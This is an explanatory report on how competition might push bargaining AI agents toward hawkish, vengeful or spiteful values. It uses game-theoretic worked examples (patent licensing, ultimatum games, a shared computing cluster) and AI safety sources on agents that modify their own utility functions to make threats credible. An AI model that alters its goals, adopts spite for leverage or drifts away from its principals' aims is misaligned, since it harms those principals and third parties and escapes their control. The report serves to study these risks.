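# Competitive drift toward hawkish and spiteful values among bargaining AI agents

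## Why a bargaining agent might change its own goals

Competitive drift toward hawkish values is a hypothetical process in which AI agents that bargain with one another come, over successive versions, to care less about what their users wanted and more about holding out, getting even or seeing a rival lose. The idea comes from game theory and AI safety research. It builds on the old observation that a party with a reputation for stubbornness or vindictiveness can sometimes get better terms than a reasonable one. Software is much easier to alter before a negotiation than a person's temperament, and whoever alters it may be able to show the other side the result.

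Suppose two rival drug companies each hold a patent that the other needs for a combined treatment. Without a deal, the first company would earn $2 million from its patent and the second $1 million. If they license the patents to each other, the treatment will earn them $13 million in total. Each company sends an AI agent to negotiate the split. The company is the agent's principal, meaning the person or group on whose behalf it acts. Both agents care only about their own company's money. If they split the extra $10 million equally, the first company ends up with $7 million and the second with $6 million.

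Before the next such negotiation, the first company rebuilds its agent. The new version prefers no deal to any deal worth less than $10 million to its company, and the company lets its rival inspect the change. The rival's agent can now get $3 million with a deal or $1 million without one, so it takes the deal. The first company has gained $3 million by giving its agent preferences that are, taken literally, mistaken. If the agent were offered $9 million, it would refuse, and the company would get only $2 million.

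The second company can do the same. If its next agent refuses anything under $9 million while the first company keeps its stubborn one, the agents need $19 million between them but have only $13 million to divide, so they reach no deal. The companies fall back on $2 million and $1 million, and patients never get the treatment.

The disagreement outcome is what each side gets if the talks fail, here $2 million and $1 million. The surplus is what agreement adds to those two sums, here $10 million. An agent's material payoff is what it gains in resources or in its principal's terms, and its subjective utility is the quantity it tries to maximize. In the first agents the two were the same. The rebuild made them differ, in a direction the literature would call toughness. This report uses "hawkish values" for any values that make an agent readier to hold out, retaliate or fight than its material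 payoff warrants.

### Schelling and the power to bind oneself

Any split that gives the first company between $2 million and $12 million, with the rest going to the second, leaves both better off than no deal, but these figures don't determine which split they will agree on. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) observed that each side would lower its demand rather than lose the deal, and that the other side knows this. They reach a deal when one side concedes because it thinks the other will not. Schelling examined how a side could make sure it was not the one to concede, and concluded that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

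Schelling's example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just announces that he will go no higher, because the seller knows the house is worth more to him. The buyer could make the announcement true by moving his business out of the neighbourhood, so that the house was worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing from the lower price. Schelling instead has him make a legally enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so the seller can work out that he would walk away. Schelling notes that the seller might be angry enough to withhold the house out of spite, but otherwise the seller accepts $16,000 and the buyer never pays the forfeit.

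The rebuilt agent in the patent case resembles the bet rather than the move. Because of its aversion to deals under $10 million, it would forfeit subjective utility by accepting one, but the aversion doesn't change how much the licence is worth to the company.

Schelling's device is a commitment, meaning a binding restriction on one's own later choices that others can see and respond to. It can fail if someone is able to lift the restriction. The seller might offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. With AI agents, the principal may be the one who can undo the commitment. If the drug company can restore its old agent overnight, its rival has good reason to ignore the agent and pressure the company instead. A commitment also fails if the seller does not know about or understand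 the bet, because the buyer has then given up his flexibility and gained nothing.

The timing of a commitment matters too. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as binding, so the first person to attach them to an offer wins. But if the two sides bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before receiving the other's. They are then bound to incompatible prices, and there is no sale.

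Schelling also saw that a person can commit by sending a delegate, who may have instructions he cannot change or incentives that differ from his principal's. For example, a car insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it covers, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. An AI agent with values that its principal does not share could make commitments more credible in the same way.

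Threats have the same structure as demands, with the added difficulty that the threatener may not want to carry them out when the time comes. This difficulty doesn't arise when a party threatens only what it would do anyway, as when a shop warns that it will match a competitor's price cut. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a simple game in which it does arise. A person called Alice chooses between Nice and Mean, and an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad, roughly human-level ability or better) prefers Nice and threatens to punish her if she chooses Mean.

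To see why the threat is empty, suppose Alice gains 3 by playing Mean, and punishment would lower her payoff by 5 and the AGI's by 2. Once Alice has played Mean, punishing her can't undo the AGI's loss and would only lower its payoff by a further 2, so it won't punish her. Alice foresees this, plays Mean and keeps her 3.

If the AGI also values punishment at 4, then after Mean it gains 4 from punishing and loses 2, so it will punish. If Alice can see that it values punishment, she expects a net loss of 2 from Mean and zero from Nice, so she plays Nice and the AGI never has to punish her. Schelling noticed the human version in 1956. He wrote that a threatener might pretend to want revenge enough to outweigh the harm to himself, but that this is probably easiest for people who really are vengeful.

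### Why agents normally guard their goals

So an agent might do better with different values. This seems to conflict with a well-known argument in AI safety. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes, unless their designers counteract this tendency. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) summarizes the reasoning with a chess example. An agent that wants to play good chess should resist changing that goal if the change would lead it to play good chess less often.

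The argument depends on the agent judging any change to its goals by the goals it has now. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that makes paperclips and is considering whether to care about thumbtacks instead. It judges the switch by the number of paperclips that would result, so it will usually decide against it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this preservation of current goals "goal-content integrity" and considered it in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself or change bodies may have little reason to protect a particular body, but a successor with other goals will not finish its work.

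Omohundro allowed exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own utility function, or might save memory by deleting a part of that function it expects never to use. The exception that matters for bargaining concerns threats. In a passage that Miller and colleagues quote in full, Omohundro suggested that an agent might add a term to its utility function "which encourages revenge even if it is costly" and then reveal the term to an opponent, who might decide not to attack if they believed it. He added that making the revelation believable "introduces additional complexities", but did not elaborate.

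In the transcript of his conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) credited the idea to Carl Shulman and explained that the exceptions all arise because an agent's utility function is physically stored somewhere in the world. It can therefore have effects other than through the actions it leads the agent to take. For example, it takes up space, and other agents can look at it. Omohundro called these "odd cases" and returned to his main theme, that systems will want to keep their goals as they are.

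Bostrom described the same exception, but his example involves trust rather than revenge. He lists "social signaling" among the reasons an agent might alter its final goals. When others can perceive an agent's goals and draw conclusions from them, the agent may gain by changing those goals to make the right impression. This is Omohundro's mechanism, and Bostrom's footnote likewise cites Shulman. In Bostrom's example, an agent that is missing out on good deals because nobody trusts it adopts keeping its promises as a final goal and lets others verify the change.

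The difference between the examples matters for competitive drift. A visible change of values can make a promise credible as easily as a threat, and the game with Alice works for both. If the AGI promises her a reward for playing Nice, it will have no reason to give it to her once she has done so, and a visible dislike of breaking its word would solve that problem too. The exception therefore implies that agents may have reason to change their values, but not that they will become harsher. How they change depends on which values the other side rewards.

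### When a change of goals makes sense

Miller and colleagues turned the exception into a set of conditions. They think three will account for most cases in which an AGI would want to change its utility function:

1. The AGI expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. The AGI cares about how other agents will interact with it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

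The first condition is probably necessary and sufficient, in their view, but it will probably hold only where the other two do. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it has little to gain from influencing others' impressions of it, and an agent cannot influence those impressions by changing values that others can't see.

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can meet the first condition because the behaviour that best serves its old goals sometimes includes changing them. Without such cases, the condition seems impossible to meet. Suppose that π is the agent's best behaviour by the standard of its old utility function, U, and that changing to U′ leads to some other behaviour, π′. Then π′ cannot beat π by that standard. If it did, the agent could adopt π′ and keep U, unless π′ included the act of changing U. In their example, a villain with a gun and a brain scanner will shoot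 unless he sees that the victim's values have changed, so it does not help the victim to act as if they had.

The same situation arises in bargaining, without the villain. Before the patent talks, the first company's agent wants its rival to believe that it will refuse $9 million. If its goals stay the same, it will accept $9 million once that is the best offer left, and a rival that can read its goals knows this in advance. Resolving to be firm doesn't help, because the agent would abandon the resolution once keeping it meant losing money. If the agent instead changed its goals so that it would still prefer to refuse at that moment, the rival could see that too.

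The conditions describe an agent that decides whether to change its own goals. In the patent case the company decided, so the first condition becomes whether the company expects to make more money from an agent that no longer cares only about money. Observability, the degree to which others can tell what an agent values, matters in either case. Miller and colleagues suggest that agents might show one another their code, or submit it to a program that reports only their utility functions. They also expect agents' behaviour to give away their values, as people's behaviour does.

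### The argument in five premises

In the cases so far, one company has rebuilt one agent, or one agent has edited itself, for a gain in one kind of negotiation, which is not yet drift. Miller and colleagues expect agents under extreme competition to give up almost all of their original goals, though the values that spread in their account include trustworthiness as well as menace. The argument that competition will push bargaining agents toward hawkish values in particular, and that people will lose out, needs five premises. These begin with the single bargain, then cover a population of agents, a line of successors (later agents that replace earlier ones), and finally the original principals, the humans who set the first agent's goals.

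1. Visible hawkish values win better terms. An agent whose stubbornness, vengefulness or spite others can see obtains a higher material payoff than an otherwise identical agent that cares about its material payoff alone. The patent case and the game with Alice show that this can happen. The premise is that it happens across enough of the bargains that agents actually face.

2. Agents, builders or selection therefore adopt such values. An agent may modify itself, as in the three conditions, or a principal may order a tougher version. It is also possible that nobody intends the change: principals keep the agents that bring home good deals and discard the others, without asking what made the good ones good.

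3. The losses when hawks meet do not halt the process. Two agents that each insist on most of the surplus get none of it, as Miller and colleagues remark of a pair that both demand 80 percent. If such losses fell heavily enough on harsh agents, milder ones would recover. The premise is that this correction fails, or comes too late.

4. The changes accumulate across successors. A single adjustment that then stays put is not drift. Here each successor starts from the values of its predecessor and moves further. The first of the three conditions leaves room for this, because an agent judges a proposed change by the goals it holds at the time, and after one change those are no longer the goals it began with.

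5. The original principals lose by it. They might lose through failed deals, through threats that agents end up carrying out, or because the agents acting in their name have stopped pursuing what they wanted. This does not follow from the other four premises. Agents could grow steadily more vengeful and still serve their principals well, so long as nobody ever provoked them.

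## Hawkish, intransigent, vengeful and spiteful values defined

Stubbornness, vengefulness and spite can each make an agent turn down a deal that would leave it better off. A simple case, which economists call the ultimatum game, is enough to distinguish them. An agent and its rival have 100 units to divide. The rival makes a final offer of 30, keeping 70 for itself. If the agent refuses, both get nothing. People who play this game for real money often refuse offers of this size.

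Let x be the agent's own material payoff and y the rival's. A selfish agent maximizes x, so it accepts an offer of 30 and would also accept 1. A hawkish agent maximizes something other than x, and its objective determines which offers it refuses.

### Four agents that might refuse 30

An intransigent agent has a minimum share, m. If it gets a share x, its utility is x when x is at least m and x − P when x is smaller, where P is a fixed penalty. No deal gives it zero. If m is 50, an offer of 30 is worth 30 − P, so the agent refuses it when P is more than 30. But with a penalty of 35, the agent would still accept 40, so its real minimum would be 35. P must be at least 50 for the agent to refuse every offer below 50. Miller and colleagues avoid this problem in their example, a $100 split, by giving the agent "enormous disutility" from any share below $80. The rival's payoff isn't part of the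 utility function, so the agent would refuse 30 even if the other 70 went to charity.

A spiteful agent does care where the 70 goes. Its utility is

U = x + αy, with α negative.

Accepting is worth 30 + 70α and refusing is worth zero, so the agent is indifferent at α = −3/7, about −0.43, and refuses if α is lower. David Levine (1998) reached the same figure for an offer of $3 out of $10 in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*. In general, the agent refuses an offer of s when α is below −s/(100 − s). At α = −0.5 it refuses anything below a third of the total, and at −0.9 anything below about 47.4. Levine assumes that nobody puts more weight on another person's payoff than on their own, which keeps α between −1 and 1, so even the most spiteful player accepts half. A spiteful agent would refuse 79, as Miller and colleagues' agent would, only if α were below about −3.8. Intransigence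 can therefore make an agent refuse very good offers that an agent with a plausible level of spite would accept.

Vengefulness adds a switch to spite:

U = x − vwy,

where v is the strength of the desire for revenge, and w is 1 if the rival has wronged the agent and 0 if it hasn't. Without a wrong, the agent accepts 30 just as a selfish one would. After a wrong, it refuses if v is above 3/7. What counts as a wrong matters as much as v does. It might be a promise that the rival broke last year, or it might be the low offer itself. Rotemberg, in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, supposes that people react with anger when others show themselves not even minimally altruistic, so that an offer of 30 gives offence through what it reveals about the person who made it.

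Levine needed something like this switch to explain how people behave. He pooled the final rounds of ultimatum experiments in four countries, where 65% of players accepted when the other side demanded about $7 or more out of $10. If each player's α were fixed, the middle group of players would need an α of −3/7 to produce that rate. Players that spiteful should have demanded $7 themselves, which was worth 3.71 to them on average, against 3.43 for $6, but the largest group demanded about $6. Levine therefore let each player's weight vary with their beliefs about the opponent. With the parameter values he chose, somewhat arbitrarily, the middle group's weight is about −0.43 against a very spiteful opponent and about −0.06 against an altruistic one. Players in his model respond to the kind of person they think they face, which is close to vengefulness but doesn't require the opponent to have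 done anything to them.

The fourth agent counts only a fraction, k, of what it loses when talks fail. If the offer of 30 is final, it counts refusing as a loss of 30 × k, so it still accepts unless k is zero or negative, meaning that it doesn't mind deadlock or enjoys it. A small positive k can change the agent's decision when refusing might win a better offer. Suppose that after a refusal the rival might raise its offer to 50, and otherwise the talks collapse. The agent stands to gain 20 or lose 30, so a selfish agent refuses only if the chance of a raise is above 60%. An agent with k = 0.25 refuses if the chance is above about 27%. At a 30% chance, it would turn down a certain 30 units for a gamble worth 15 on average.

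A taste for risk would have a similar effect, because fighting usually widens the range of possible outcomes. Mia Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024) lists it with spite and vengefulness among the preferences that could draw AI systems into conflict. Taylor wrote the agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how conflict between AI systems could cause vast suffering.

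### Spite and its neighbours

The same group produced the definition of spite that fits this subject best. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define it as "a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions". A terminal preference is one that an agent holds for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. They give three examples:

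- Generalized spite is a desire to frustrate other agents in general. In the formula, α is negative towards everyone.
- Vengefulness, or retributivism, is a desire to harm those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm.
- Group-specific spite is a desire to harm agents associated with a particular group, so α is negative towards them and perhaps zero or positive towards everyone else.

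By this definition, vengefulness is a kind of spite but intransigence is not. The definition is slightly broader than the formula, because y measures only the rival's material payoff and a rival may care about other things. If one of the drug companies cared more about patients getting the combined treatment than about royalties, a spiteful agent would have reason to block the treatment even if that cost the company little money.

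Selfishness is the case where α is zero. A selfish agent will take all 100 units if it can, leaving the rival with nothing, but it won't give up any units just to make the rival poorer. Sadism is a desire for others to suffer, whereas spite is a desire for them not to get what they want. The two often go together in people, but an agent can have one without the other. For example, a spiteful agent can want a company to lose a licence that the company wants, even though a company can't feel pain.

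Inequity aversion is harder to separate from spite. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's standard 1999 model, an agent that is behind has utility x − e(y − x), where e measures how much it dislikes being behind. An agent that is ahead has utility x − g(x − y), where g measures something like guilt. The offer of 30 leaves the agent 40 behind, so it is worth 30 − 40e, and the agent refuses if e is above 0.75. On offers below half, this agent behaves exactly like a spiteful one, because its utility rearranges to (1 + e)x − ey, which ranks those offers in the same order as x + αy with α = −e/(1 + e). For e = 0.75, α is again −3/7.

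*Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) draws on this equivalence to show that, in its model, a player refuses positive offers if and only if the player has some degree of spite. But the paper counts a dislike of being behind as spite and leaves reciprocity out of the model, so the result doesn't mean that everyone who refuses a low offer wants to see others do badly, or that nobody refuses out of revenge.

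A spiteful agent differs from one that dislikes inequality in both directions when it is ahead. If it holds 60 and the rival 40, the spiteful agent would like the 40 to shrink, and the other would not. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe look for this kind of difference in the dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other has no say. They apply their model to data from an earlier experiment and predict that some people who refuse low offers would give nothing away as dictators, while others would give away a substantial share. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates e for language models from the offers they accept, and g from the offers they make in the ultimatum game. The estimate of g is open to doubt, because a proposer with no sense of guilt may still offer half if it expects the responder to refuse a smaller offer.

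Biologists define spite by the act rather than the motive. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) quotes a definition that comes from W. D. Hamilton, the willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. Refusing a final offer of 30 out of 100 fits that pattern because the agent loses 30 and the rival loses 70, even if the agent is merely intransigent and doesn't care about the rival's loss. Refusing 60 doesn't fit because the agent loses more than the rival. Harm that leaves the agent no worse off doesn't fit either.

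Finally, an agent may punish on principle. Macé and colleagues do not count an agent as vengeful if it punishes norm-breakers for instrumental reasons, and they want AI systems to be able to punish sometimes. Taylor likewise separates norm enforcement and deterrence, which she considers desirable, from "punitiveness", a tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments. A principled punisher might refuse 30 to uphold a norm of fair offers. It would choose a milder response if that worked as well, and it would see the rival's loss as a downside of enforcing the norm, whereas a vengeful agent wants the rival to lose.

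### A tough policy and a tough value

An agent can also refuse 30 without having any hawkish values. Suppose the same two agents divide 100 units ten times, and the rival offers 30 each time until it is refused once, then offers 50. An agent that always accepts collects 300. An agent that refuses the first offer and accepts the rest collects 450, so a purely selfish agent refuses. It has a hawkish policy, meaning it is tough because that gets it more units. An agent with a hawkish value is tough even when that doesn't get it more, and might refuse 30 even in the last round.

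In the patent case, the company had a hawkish policy, which it would have reason to change if rivals stopped giving in. Its rebuilt agent had a hawkish value, so it would have no such reason.

A single refusal can't show whether an agent is being tough to gain something or for its own sake. An observer can find out by removing everything the agent could gain by being tough and seeing whether it still refuses. The offer has to be final, the parties must never meet again, and nobody else can learn what happened. People often still refuse under these conditions. Macé and colleagues quote a 2019 review of research on revenge by Joshua Jackson, Virginia Choi and Michele Gelfand, which notes that players in economic games take revenge on partners they know they won't meet again.

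*Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* describes an even stricter test. The experimenters gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous others at no cost to themselves, in a way the victims could not recognize as spite. Most participants clustered at the two extremes, either consistently harming others or consistently leaving them alone. This test can show whether someone's α is negative but not how negative, because a person with an α of −0.01 would also do harm if it were free. The size can be measured only when harm costs the person something, as it does when a player gives up 30.

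Once strategic reasons are ruled out, changing the offer can distinguish the values. The table assumes a single meeting that nobody else observes. In the second column, a lottery sets the split, but the agent can still refuse it. The vengeful agent treats a low offer as a wrong only if the rival chose it.

| Agent | Rival offers 30, keeps 70 | Lottery sets the same split | Rival offers 30, keeps 20 | Agent has 60 and can destroy the rival's 40 for free |
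|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, or discounts the cost of conflict (k = 0.25) | accepts | accepts | accepts | indifferent |
| Intransigent (m = 50, P = 50) | refuses | refuses | refuses | indifferent |
| Spiteful (α = −0.5) | refuses | refuses | accepts | destroys it |
| Vengeful (v = 0.5) | refuses | accepts | accepts | indifferent |
| Inequity-averse (e = 1, g = 0.25) | refuses | refuses | accepts | leaves it |

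Language models complicate this, because a refusal may come from neither a policy nor a value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested refused unfair offers more often after the experimenters had induced sadness or disgust, as people do. It adds that the models may match people because the ultimatum game is widely studied and its results are well represented in their training data. A model that repeats a pattern from that data might behave quite differently in a patent negotiation. Taylor's standard guards against mistaking such repetition for a preference. In a wide range of contexts, including some unlike those in its training, the system must choose actions that it believes will bring about the preferred outcome.

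Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, add poor planning to the possible explanations. A model that contributes little to a common pot may care little about others, or it may fail to think beyond the current round. They had three language models play social dilemmas with a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt, and estimated the models' preferences and planning errors together. Preferences inferred from standard choice tests did not consistently predict how the models played, while estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others. The method can't measure spite directly without modification, because it doesn't allow a negative weight on the partner's payoff. But the result is a reason to distrust any claim about a model's values that rests on one kind of test.

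### How spite changes the look of a fight

Macé and colleagues are mainly concerned with spite because it can make an agent fight when it would otherwise settle. In their account, destructive conflict happens when agents are unsure how the other side will bargain and take a risk for a better outcome. A spiteful agent is more willing to take that risk. It minds the destruction of resources less, because the rival loses them too, and it finds victory more rewarding, because the rival ends up with less.

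Suppose the rival now offers 45 of the 100 units, and refusing leads to a fight that destroys 20 units and gives the other 80 to the winner. Each side is equally likely to win. A selfish agent settles, because 45 is more than the 40 it would get on average by fighting. For an agent with α = −0.5, the settlement is worth 17.5, because the rival would keep 55. Fighting is worth 80 if the agent wins and −40 if it loses, or 20 on average, so it fights.

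Both effects that Macé and colleagues describe appear in these numbers. The fight destroys 20 units, so each side loses 10 on average. A selfish agent counts all 10 as a loss, while the spiteful agent counts only 5, because the rival's loss makes up for half of its own. Winning rather than settling is worth 35 to the selfish agent and 62.5 to the spiteful one. Defeat is also worse for the spiteful agent, since the rival then has everything that is left, but the balance still shifts towards fighting. Faced with this offer, a selfish agent will fight only if its chance of winning is better than 56%, while the spiteful agent needs only about a 48% chance.

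Macé and colleagues add that spite does not by definition increase the expected losses from conflict. Those losses also depend on how often fights break out, and a rival that knows about the spite can change its offer. In this example, the spiteful agent will settle for 47, which leaves the rival 53 instead of the 40 it could expect from a fight. A rival that doesn't know about the spite offers 45, and the two fight.

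## When visible spite pays: a worked two-agent example

If the rival in that example had known about the spite, the spiteful agent could have ended up with 2 units more than a selfish one. The first premise of the drift argument holds only if gains like this are common. Economists have worked out in detail when visible spite benefits the spiteful agent, in models where each side knows exactly what the other values.

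Most of these models follow the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992. Standard evolutionary game theory models which actions spread when each individual has a fixed action. Güth and Yaari instead gave individuals preferences and let them choose the actions that best satisfied those preferences. Material payoffs then determine which preferences spread, so if someone gives up $10 for revenge and enjoys it immensely, only the loss of $10 counts. Alger and Weibull (2018) report in their survey, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, that a preference for reciprocity could persist in Güth and Yaari's own example.

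A value is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone holds it, a rare alternative cannot displace it. In a large population whose members meet at random, a newcomer with unusual values hardly ever meets another newcomer. Whether its values spread therefore depends on how its earnings against the common type compare with what members of that type earn against each other. Two companies choosing goals for their AI agents make much the same comparison when each considers whether a different agent would earn more against its rival's current one.

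### A contest over shared capacity

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, used this approach to ask whether evolution favours altruistic or selfish attitudes. In their game, two agents, i and j, each choose a number, a_i and a_j, at the same time. Agent i's material payoff is

a_i(κa_j + m − a_i),

where m is a positive constant and κ (kappa) measures how the other agent's choice affects i. Each agent maximizes its own payoff plus α times its rival's, as in the formula for spite given earlier, and each can see the other's α.

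In this example, κ = −1 and m = 12. Two companies share a computing cluster, and each sends an AI agent to book capacity. Jobs run more slowly as the cluster fills up, so each unit of capacity is worth 12 minus the total number booked. The agents compete over quantities rather than haggle over a fixed sum. Neither can make or reject an offer, talks can't collapse, and the companies' combined earnings depend on how much the agents book.

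A selfish agent does best by booking 6 units minus half of whatever its rival books. If both agents are selfish, they book 4 units each, a unit is worth 4, and each company earns 16. If each agent booked 3 instead, a unit would be worth 6 and each company would earn 18, the most each can earn when both book the same amount. But a selfish agent whose rival booked 3 would book 4.5 and earn 20.25, so two selfish agents don't stay at 3 each.

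Now the first company gives its agent a spite weight of −1/3 and lets the second company see the change. Every unit the agent books makes the rival's units less valuable, and the agent counts a third of that loss as a gain. It therefore sets its booking by subtracting only a third of the rival's booking from 6. The rival is still selfish and follows its old rule. The only pair of bookings that fits both rules is 4.8 for the spiteful agent and 3.6 for the selfish one. A unit is then worth 3.6, so the first company earns 17.28 and the second 12.96.

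The first company has gained 1.28 because its rival backed down. A selfish agent could not get the same gain by announcing that it would book 4.8, because the rival could see that, once it had cut back to 3.6, the agent would rather book 4.2. Spite removes that temptation, much as the bet did for Schelling's house buyer.

The spiteful agent books more than its company's interests call for, but a little spite by itself lowers its earnings only slightly. With α = −0.1, it would book 4.2 units against a rival that stuck to 4, and would earn 15.96 instead of 16. Because the rival actually cuts back to about 3.87, the spiteful agent earns about 16.48. A slight departure from an agent's best choice barely lowers its payoff, while the rival's reaction can matter a good deal. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every game with a continuous range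 of actions, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals, some amount of distortion benefits the player.

This theorem supports the first premise less strongly than it seems to, because it covers altruism and overconfidence as well as spite. It also allows the beneficial amount of a distortion to be negative, which in the case of spite means kindness.

### Where the spite stops growing

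The second company can make the same change. If it does, both agents have α = −1/3, each books 4.5 units, a unit is worth only 3, and each company earns 13.5, less than the 16 it earned at the start.

Neither company gains by switching back to a selfish agent on its own. If the first company did so, its agent would cut its booking to 3.6 while the rival booked 4.8, and the company would earn 12.96, less than the 13.5 it earns with the spiteful agent. Making the agent more spiteful doesn't help either. The following table shows the first company's earnings for three values of its own agent's α and three of its rival's.

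| First company's agent | Rival selfish | Rival α = −1/3 | Rival α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 16 | 12.96 | 9 |
| α = −1/3 | 17.28 | 13.5 | 8 |
| α = −1 | 18 | 12 | 0 |

In the middle column, −1/3 does best, and it still would if the table included every possible α. A pair of agents with that weight is therefore stable.

Bester and Güth did not find this outcome because they let agents be selfish or altruistic but not spiteful, so with a negative κ their model came to rest at selfishness. Alger and Weibull credit Bolle and Possajennikov with pointing this out. Possajennikov (1999), in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, found that spite is stable for a large set of parameters once the model allows it. His stable value has a simple form, which DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, state in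 the notation used here:

α = κ/(2 − κ).

For κ = −1 this gives −1/3.

The formula comes from the fact that a selfish agent takes its rival's booking as given, while its company knows that the rival will look at the new agent and adjust. Let r be the amount by which the rival reduces its booking for each extra unit that the company's own agent books. If the rival has spite weight α, then r = κ(1 + α)/2. In the cluster, a selfish rival gives up half a unit for each extra unit, and a rival with α = −1/3 gives up a third.

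Each unit the rival cuts from its booking is worth κa_i to the company. The rival cuts r units for each extra unit the company's agent books, so the company would like its agent to add κra_i to the value of booking one more unit. Spite adds ακa_j. If both agents book the same amount, these two terms are equal exactly when α = r. The stable value therefore solves α = κ(1 + α)/2, and rearranging gives the formula. At that value, the spiteful agent books as much as a selfish agent that took the rival's retreat into account.

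The spite stops growing because a spiteful rival retreats less than a selfish one, so the more spite there already is, the less a company gains by adding to it. Suppose both agents had gone past the stable point to α = −1/2. Each company would earn 11.52, and either could raise its earnings to about 11.90 by softening its agent to −1/3. At any shared level other than −1/3, a company earns more by moving its agent slightly toward −1/3.

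The restriction to small changes matters because the most profitable spite weight against a selfish rival is −1, not −1/3. It earns 18 and leaves the rival with 9. An agent with that weight maximizes the gap between its own payoff and its rival's, and it books 6 units whatever its rival does. If both companies switched to −1 at once, their agents would book all 12 units, a unit would be worth nothing, and neither company would earn anything.

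Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, give conditions under which selection must settle on a single value. They treat the choice of values as a game and repeatedly eliminate any value that does worse than some other value against every remaining opponent. If only one value survives, a population that starts with every possible value will converge on it. The cluster example narrowly fails this test because a weight of −1 and selfishness are best replies to each other, so neither can be eliminated. The claim that drift in the cluster stops at −1/3 therefore depends on companies changing their agents gradually.

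### The same game with a positive κ

Now let κ be 0.5 and keep m at 12. Suppose the two drug companies have licensed their patents to each other, and each has an agent that decides how much work the company puts into its half of the combined treatment. Each unit of a company's work is worth 12, plus half of its partner's work, minus all of its own.

Two selfish agents do 8 units of work each, and each company earns 64. The formula now gives a stable α of +1/3, so the agents that spread are altruistic. Two of these altruistic agents do 9 units each, and each company earns 67.5. If they cooperated fully, they would do 12 units each, and each company would earn 72.

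One altruistic agent is enough to begin the change. If the first company's agent has α = 1/3 and the second's is selfish, they do about 8.73 and 8.18 units of work respectively. The first company earns 64.26, slightly more than the 64 it would earn with a selfish agent, because its partner sees that the altruist will work hard and finds it worthwhile to work harder too. The partner earns 66.94, so it gains more from the altruism than the first company does, but the first company is still better off choosing the altruist. With a spiteful agent (α = −1/3), it would have earned only about 62.9. The altruist does well because selfish partners behave differently towards it. As Alger and Weibull stress, it doesn't rely on meeting other altruists, which it would hardly ever do while they were rare.

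So competition between the same two companies, each interested only in its own earnings, can make their agents either harsher or kinder. In both cases, each company chooses the agent that draws a better response from the other side. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that in this game, both sides earn less at the spiteful stable point than two selfish players would, and more at the altruistic one. As κ rises towards 1, the altruistic outcome gets closer to full cooperation.

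### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two agents' actions strategic substitutes if each wants to do less when the other does more, as in the cluster, and strategic complements if each wants to do more, as in the joint work on the treatment. Alger and Weibull summarize their 2012 result, which holds well beyond Bester and Güth's game. When players can see each other's values and meet at random, substitutes favour spite and complements favour altruism. Selfishness is stable only if neither player's action affects how much the other wants to do.

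When κ is negative in Bester and Güth's game, spite is advantageous because each agent cuts back when the other does more. A negative κ also means that each agent's action harms the other, but the formula for the direction of drift in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* shows that this harm isn't what makes spite advantageous.

In an arms race, each side's weapons harm the other, but each side builds more when the other does, so the actions are complements. If one side adopts a visibly spiteful agent, that agent builds more and the other side matches it, which leaves the first side worse off. A slightly altruistic agent would build less, and its rival could then build less too. Visible spite has the opposite effect when two companies share the work of monitoring a network for intruders. Each company's effort helps the other, but each does less when the other does more. A spiteful agent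 does less than its share, and a selfish rival that sees this makes up part of the shortfall.

Alger and Weibull apply the distinction to human history, suggesting that natural selection could have sustained more altruism among hunters than among gatherers. Hunting big game usually takes teamwork, in which one hunter's effort makes another's more valuable. But when roots and berries are scarce, people who gather more leave others with further to walk.

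Negotiations between AI agents would include both kinds. Agents claiming shares of a limited resource, such as computing capacity, radio spectrum or a fishing quota, are in a position like the cluster's if a large claim by one makes the others reduce theirs. So are agents deciding how much to contribute to something everyone can use. Joint research projects are more like the combined treatment. So are many price contests, because a shop can afford to raise its prices when a competitor does. Giving agents one fixed temperament for all of these would help in some and hurt in others.

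Possajennikov showed that whether agents treat each other's actions as substitutes or complements depends on the values that have evolved as well as on their circumstances. In the cluster, an agent with α = −1 doesn't respond to its rival, and an agent with α below −1 would book more when its rival booked more.

All of this assumes that each agent can see the other's α and adjusts its action in response. Possajennikov found that only selfishness is stable when values are hidden. Spite also gains nothing against a rival that has already fixed its booking.

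### Owners who choose their managers' goals

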